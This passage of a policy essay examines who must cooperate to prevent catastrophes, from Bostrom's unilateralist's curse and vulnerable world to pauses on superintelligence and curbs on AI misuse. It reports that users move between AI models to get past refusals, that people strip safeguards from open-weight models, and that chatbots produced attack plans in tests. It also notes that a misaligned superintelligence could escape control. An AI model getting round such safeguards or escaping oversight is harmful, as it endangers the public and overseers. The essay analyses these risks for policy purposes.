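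Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people act alone less often than they would on their own judgement. They could pool their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, they can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, and raise that threshold as the number of people able to act grows. American microbiologists followed the principle in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the next year.

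One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is much weaker when a mistake is irreversible, because one unilateral act that starts an epidemic can outweigh the good done by nine others.

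The curse also works in reverse, because one actor can block something good. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. If a ban on a dangerous technology took effect only after every country had ratified it, any country could block it in the same way.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if safety depended on restraint by almost everyone. He imagines a world in which people could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep such a simple discovery secret for long or remove all glass and metal from the world. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

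Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no institution reliably settles the most serious conflicts between states. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

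Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops attacks in advance, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
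| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution by everyone able to use it |

Scientists have made large mistakes about new technology, which makes Type 0 less far-fetched than it sounds. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the 6 that American physicists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the hydrogen bomb calculation and not the 1945 one.

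Bostrom considers other remedies but finds them too weak to rely on. He thinks stopping all technological progress is hopeless and would mean giving up a great deal, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up defences against them. Changing people's motives would have to succeed almost completely. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because devastating civilisation with a new weapon might take hundreds of such people or just one.

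That leaves much more effective policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At his illustrative price of $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost a little over $1 trillion annually. If a single attack could kill billions, no country could be allowed to opt out, so some global authority would have to compel those that refused. Bostrom presents this as a reason to strengthen both policing and global governance, but says he has not weighed it against all the reasons not to.

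The main argument against building a mass surveillance system is the risk of tyranny. A government with such a system could find every opponent before they organised, and a world government captured by one faction would leave no other country to flee to or learn from. Even an unused system would be dangerous because a later ruler could switch it on, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

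More governments would have to behave well than the reply assumes. Suppose each of the UN's 193 member states had such a system and a 1 percent chance per decade of using it against its own people. The restraint formula gives about an 86 percent chance that at least one would do so in a decade. Safeguards can also disappear quietly, as the warrant requirement did in the Malian surveillance system.

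The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has never seen data showing that small groups have become able to do more damage over time, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. His first point makes universal surveillance hard to justify now, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because past trends would give little warning of a sudden discovery. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for workers in certain laboratories.

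### Nuclear war: a few states

Preventing nuclear war depends on restraint by a small number of governments. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2019, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. Other countries have little control over whether such a war happens, though hunger after a large one could kill more people in those countries than in the ones that fought.

Restraint is easier with nuclear weapons because deterrence gives each state that has them a selfish reason for it. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first without retaliation. This required no treaty or trust, but leaders did have to keep control of their weapons and judge warnings correctly. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the country's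 nuclear briefcases.

Reducing nuclear arsenals takes much more cooperation than leaving them unused. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, but the two countries made only limited cuts. They did show that enemies can check on each other. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The treaty ended in 2019.

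Bargains of this kind are possible when few countries have to agree. The United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so an agreement between the two could remove most of them. In a two-party agreement, each side can also credibly threaten to stop complying if the other cheats. Barrett shows that this threat weakens as more countries join, because resuming the harmful activity to punish one cheater also hurts every member that complied.

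Keeping the number of nuclear states small depends on restraint by every state without nuclear weapons. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight each other, and a tenth would add nine more. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but a new nuclear state usually wants the weapon because it has at least one enemy.

### Famine: donors and the warring parties

Famine relief needs neither worldwide agreement nor restraint by everyone. In a besieged town it needs money from donors and permission from whoever controls the roads:

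food delivered = min(food that donors pay for, food that the warring parties let through)

Donors' contributions add up, so one generous government can make up for several that give little. But whoever lets the least food through limits how much arrives. If donors pay for 10,000 tonnes and an army lets only 1,000 into a town, doubling the donations feeds no one else there.

Sudan's earlier civil war illustrates both possibilities. After a famine in 1988, the United Nations persuaded the government and the southern rebels to let relief through under Operation Lifeline Sudan. But the government kept the power to refuse flights, and when it banned them in part of the south in early 1998, a famine there got worse.

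Very few people therefore have to agree, but some of them may want the famine. Unlike an asteroid impact, a famine can be deliberate, because a commander may expect to win by starving a town. Other governments can press that commander by withholding weapons or money, so the countries that supply these matter far more than the rest of the world. One arms supplier's threat to stop deliveries would do more than a treaty against starvation signed by many distant countries.

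### Superintelligence: everyone, or a few?

AI Impacts divides the problem of superintelligence into parts. Working out how to make a superintelligent system safe is a best-shot problem, because one group's discovery could help every developer who used it. Avoiding a race to build one before anyone knows how to make it safe depends on restraint by everyone who could build one.

The unilateralist's curse applies especially strongly here. Suppose ten developers could build an unsafe superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. Developers also have selfish reasons to proceed. As Bostrom points out, developers who correctly judge a system unsafe may still launch it because they fear losing the lead to someone more reckless.

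In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt "must extend to all countries". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next developer would probably catch up a couple of years later.

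Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which may be its most controversial part.

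The case for restricting research rests mostly on how quickly the computing needed to reach a given ability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, so its developer would no longer need approval. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this period to about 14 months.

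But cooperation among a few states might be enough for a while, because few can currently train frontier models. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a few states would no longer be enough, because the model can run on a few chips and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy.

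*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two leading powers could sustain a pause. In its example, the follower is six months behind but gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, those ideas run out, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leading country could therefore pause alone for longer than its lead suggests, though not indefinitely.

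In Gan's model, a joint pause works as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. This becomes harder over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The later a country secretly resumed work, the faster it would progress and the less time its rival would have to respond. With Gan's numbers, the agreement is viable for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if it includes matched, verified safety research. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start.

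Those periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to hold AI at roughly the level of the best human experts. Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not real capabilities, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The model also includes only two countries, so a third developer would be an additional problem.

Leading companies would have even more trouble than states. As *Who Can Say No?* points out, a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Several leading companies could pause together, but they have no power to stop a newcomer. Everyone could instead join one international project and ban all others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that this would require perhaps unprecedented coordination, and warns that a successful project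 could become powerful relative to any single member state.

Some people hope one careful developer could protect everyone by building a safe superintelligence first and using it to stop dangerous ones. That would make the whole task a best-shot problem. Everyone else would depend on the developer's judgement about safety, made under pressure to finish first, and on its willingness to give up power afterwards.

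Supporters of a worldwide halt and supporters of an agreement among a few countries disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. If it needs a year or two, the United States and China could probably provide that time between them. If it needs decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, nearly every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues would also start with the United States and China, which would then use trade, security guarantees and sanctions to bring in the others, but in 2025 they judged that neither government was worried enough to take the first step.

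A halt could also give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Their proposed monitoring is also far narrower than Bostrom's tags. Inspectors would watch data centres, chip factories and the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers able to advance the field, but not the other 8 billion people. The monitoring could stay that narrow only while training needed large numbers of specialised chips. If an ordinary home computer were enough, enforcing the halt would require surveillance close to what Bostrom describes.

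## Who would have to cooperate to prevent AI misuse

An attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe with AI has to get past several groups of people who don't usually work together. An AI developer can refuse to help, a DNA manufacturer can turn down an order, police can uncover the plot, and doctors can contain the disease. If these checks work independently, then

chance that an attack gets through = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

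where each f is the chance that one check fails. Five checks that each fail half the time would together let through about 3 percent of attacks. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone able to beat one check is likely to be better than average at beating the next.

Within each group, an attacker can look for the member who does the least to prevent misuse. If 95 of 100 companies check their customers, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of avoiding a check by picking a company at random, and a much better chance by continuing to look. The effect of one company not checking depends on the kind of check.

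| Where people can stop misuse | Who has to take part | What one that stays out undoes | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed AI models | A handful of leading developers, and more as others catch up | The others' refusals, for any user who switches | Weakest link |
| Open-weight models | Everyone who publishes a sufficiently capable model | The protection everywhere, because nobody can recall the copies | Weakest link |
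| DNA synthesis | Every manufacturer | The others' checks, for the orders it accepts | Weakest link |
| Infrastructure | Tens of thousands of operators | Mostly the safety of its own customers | Mostly a sum |
| Police and intelligence | Services wherever attackers live or plan | Arrests in its own territory, though a foreign service may still find the plot | Best shot for finding a plot, weakest link for denying refuge |
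| Public health | Every country for early detection, one good laboratory for a vaccine | Early warning of outbreaks that start there | Weakest link for detection, best shot for vaccines |

### Developers of closed models

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can block requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Few companies train the most capable models, which makes an agreement among them fairly easy to arrange. But Anthropic found that one group turned to other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, finds that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between subjects, so a user refused by one company could try others.

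Other tests had similar results. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed (The Express Tribune, *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests*, 2026). *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators asked chatbots to plan terrorist attacks and got workable plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Juelich's examples are bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. Developers have put most of their effort into blocking help with biological and chemical weapons, so these results don't show that the filters for those weapons are equally weak.

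The gap is partly deliberate. The US government's testing agreements with the main developers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* finds no apparent plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges developers to take conventional attacks about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction. It argues that this is in their own interest because a major attack could bring heavy-handed regulation. But the present emphasis seems right for preventing catastrophic misuse, since a bomb plot is very unlikely to kill thousands.

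David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it described and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate (Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*). This is a benefit of closed models, and one company's warning can help all the others. But a company can report only the misuse it catches, so its cases don't show how much it missed.

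Companies also have less reason to spend money on safeguards than the public would like. The researcher Peter Slattery, discussing the Delphi survey of AI experts for MIT Sloan, notes that the people best able to reduce the risks are not the ones most likely to be harmed by them. Competition makes this worse, so he thinks laws and treaties may be necessary.

### Laws and accords

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest legal duties. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties apply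 to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer could avoid them by leaving the EU market, but it would lose many customers.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, but the law doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so a company with a weak plan could still comply. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for a company worth hundreds of billions.

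The US federal government has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of AI models before release and a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) According to a Reuters report of December 2026, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", the six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

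An accord among six American companies could still do a lot to prevent misuse, because they include most of the developers with the best models. But it doesn't bind Chinese developers or smaller companies, and a signatory could abandon it without breaking any law. Governments can act much more forcefully. In June 2026, a US directive restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

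### Open-weight models

The publisher of an open-weight model gives up nearly all these powers. It can't see what users ask, ban them or make them install better safeguards. According to Barnett, the best open models are about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive. It is therefore much easier to restrict the training of a dangerous model than its use.

 

People already routinely remove the safeguards from open models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on one hosting site whose safeguards people had deliberately removed. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but with current methods a determined user can still remove them.

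Many developers would have to withhold the weights of their capable models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese companies that publish capable open-weight models, and American and European companies publish them too. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If that continues, the safeguards on a new closed model will protect the public for well under a year before someone publishes an equally capable model without them, and the delay will help only if defenders use it to prepare.

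Open models also have large benefits. Companies can adapt them, run them cheaply and keep their data on their own machines. Outside researchers can study them closely, and no supplier can switch them off. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* credits them with preventing the concentration of power, though it adds that they require strong defences. Limiting the best AI to a few companies and governments would help anyone inside them who wanted to misuse it to seize power. For this reason, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts some restrictions, but only if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

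In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

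The committees' evidence on misuse is more worrying than their evidence on dependence. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source AI hacking tool with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

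The chairs' main remedy is a national effort to build competitive American open models. That might reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop misuse, because a terrorist can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. Keeping Chinese models out of government work would not stop an attacker either.

A more promising policy would be to test each model for a few dangerous abilities, delay publication of the models that have them, and leave the rest open. Every capable publisher would have to comply, but a few governments have authority over nearly all of them. The committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They treat this as a commercial threat to American users, although the restriction would also make misuse harder.

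### How a first major attack might come about

In October 2026 Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They assume that an attack has happened and examine which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments made it possible. The paper contains two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

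Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he expects a major biological, chemical or cyber attack, since those are the dangers that most concern companies and government institutes. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. "Major" here means above the threshold in California's SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so such an attack could fall far short of a catastrophe.

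The prediction about models rules out little except the use of a well-protected closed model, but it suggests that extra safeguards at the most careful companies will achieve less than basic safeguards elsewhere. The prediction may be hard to check because, although a developer can search its records after an attack, someone who ran an open model at home may leave no trace of having used AI.

The expectation about weapons is more doubtful. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. The group has repeatedly killed more than 50 people in a single attack with guns and bombs, so AI may already have played some part in an attack of that size. Whether such an attack would count as "AI-enabled" depends on how much the AI contributed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism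 will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its most important uses.

### Makers of synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, a manufacturer compares each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and confirms the customer's identity and that they have a legitimate reason to buy. Many large manufacturers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which they founded in 2009. Screening costs money, so under a voluntary system, companies that skip it can charge less than those that screen.

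Governments have moved slowly towards compulsory rules. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from manufacturers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU.

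Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link problem, but an easier one to solve than open-weight AI. There are far fewer DNA manufacturers than potential attackers, and most of their customers are universities and companies that depend on public money or public approval. If the large research funders all refused to pay for DNA from manufacturers that don't screen, a company anywhere in the world would lose most of its market by not screening. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in much the same way. A company could still survive on less careful customers, so governments would also need to inspect and prosecute.

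Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND researchers propose nine measures, which combine controls on materials with limits on information, early detection and deterrence. Steph Guerra, the lead author of the proposal, suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse. Restricting data could slow medical research, and it would work only if other countries' databases had similar limits.

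### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined. It has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has several hundred. Negotiators spent years working on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose defence and business secrets.

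A country can sign a treaty and still violate it. The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action.

Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is difficult to verify because vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment. Even if Anthropic read scientists' conversations with Claude, it couldn't tell whether some of their work was for weapons. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could search publications and trade records for suspicious patterns, but inspectors would still have to visit laboratories.

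Countries have found it easier to agree about terrorists. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Many governments have been slow to pass the necessary laws, often because they lack money and trained staff.

### Operators, police and doctors

The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, many run by small towns. A system that neglects its security mainly endangers its own customers, so each improvement helps even if the neighbours do nothing. Shared software, however, makes the systems more dependent on one another. Cooperation can fail even within a single country. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their water system inspections, but it withdrew the requirement after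 three states and industry groups challenged it in court.

One good tip can be enough for police to stop an attack. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who was making ricin, after a warning from a foreign intelligence service. Several countries can investigate the same suspect, and only one has to succeed. But foreign tips don't help if the local police can't or won't act, as in territory that an armed group controls. An attacker working alone with an open model may also leave no signs for anyone to notice.

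An epidemic can begin in a country that had no part in the attack. Early detection depends on clinics and laboratories there, and on a government willing to report an outbreak even though doing so could reduce trade and tourism. Wealthier countries can pay for the laboratories, but they can't make the government report an outbreak. Once someone has identified the disease, the rest of the world can work on vaccines without that government's help.

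### Defences that need nobody's consent

Some measures protect a country whatever its rivals, AI developers or terrorists decide to do. Cleaner indoor air is one, using ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light that kills germs. If cleaning covers a share s of all transmission and stops a fraction e of it, the reproduction number falls to

R × (1 − s × e)

Suppose R is 2, 60 percent of transmission would happen in buildings with good air cleaning, and the equipment stops 80 percent of that. R would fall to 1.04, and ten initial infections would lead to about 22 in the twentieth round instead of 10 million. If masks and testing cut R by another tenth, it would drop below 1 and the outbreak would die out. These numbers are invented, and no country has cleaned the air in nearly that many buildings. Air cleaning would also do little against a disease that does not spread through the air.

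Vaccines are the clearest best-shot defence, since one laboratory's success can protect everyone. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within eleven months of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and an international coalition now aims to cut that to 100 days. Sharing vaccines is harder than inventing them, as poorer countries found in 2021. Governments restrict exports in an emergency, so a country that wants a secure supply has to build factories and stockpile protective equipment beforehand.

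Good preparation may also discourage attacks. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra argues for a layered defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become more advanced. RAND treats a fast public health response as a form of deterrence. Such preparation could influence a government or organised group that expects military or political gain, but it would matter less to someone who wanted attention or didn't care how the attack ended.

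Patching software requires one organisation to write the fix and everyone else to install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly used for spying. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April, and the NotPetya malware used it in June to spread among computers whose owners had not installed the fix. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so a single unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network. Spare transformers, paper records and staff who can run equipment by hand provide some protection even against flaws that nobody has found.

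### Is misuse easier to cooperate on than superintelligence?

The best reason to expect governments to cooperate against AI misuse is that they all fear terrorists. Even rival governments would all suffer from an uncontrolled epidemic, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 shows that rivals can accept binding duties against a common enemy. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed particular concern about AI risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity. Fighting misuse also doesn't require anyone to give up advanced AI, whereas halting superintelligence would mean giving up what might be the most valuable technology ever made.

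Partial success also helps more against misuse than against a misaligned superintelligence. Screening orders at half the world's DNA factories stops some attackers, and countries can learn from an attack that kills a hundred people. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped control, people might not get a second attempt at controlling it. Air cleaning, vaccines and software patches can help protect a country from misuse, but nothing similar would reliably protect it from a superintelligence built in another country.

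Far more people could misuse AI than could build a superintelligence. Inspectors could check that two governments had paused their largest training runs, but nobody could take back the open models that people have already downloaded.

China's priorities could also make limits on open models harder to negotiate than limits on superintelligence. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would interfere with their plans less than a ban on publishing models that spread Chinese technology around the world. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. An agreement to test whether open models help with biological weapons would suit such talks, but each side would suspect the other of using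 it to hold back a competitor. The House committees' accusation that Chinese companies copied American models through fraudulent accounts shows how little trust there is.

The largest obstacle is that governments want many of the same tools. The National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret because it was useful, and intelligence services in several countries have used Claude for surveillance. A ruler gains nothing from a superintelligence that nobody can control, but may gain a great deal from AI that finds dissidents or disables an enemy's power grid. Self-interest therefore discourages leaders from limiting their own misuse of AI, even though it favours restraint on superintelligence, at least among those who believe the danger is real.

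Few people can stop a government from misusing AI. Independent courts and legislatures can, and so can officials who refuse orders. A company can refuse to sell to a government, but the government may turn to a competitor or an open model. Other countries can impose sanctions, though the most powerful states are the hardest to punish. Cooperation against terrorists is probably easier than a worldwide halt to superintelligence, but cooperation to limit governments' own use of AI may be harder.
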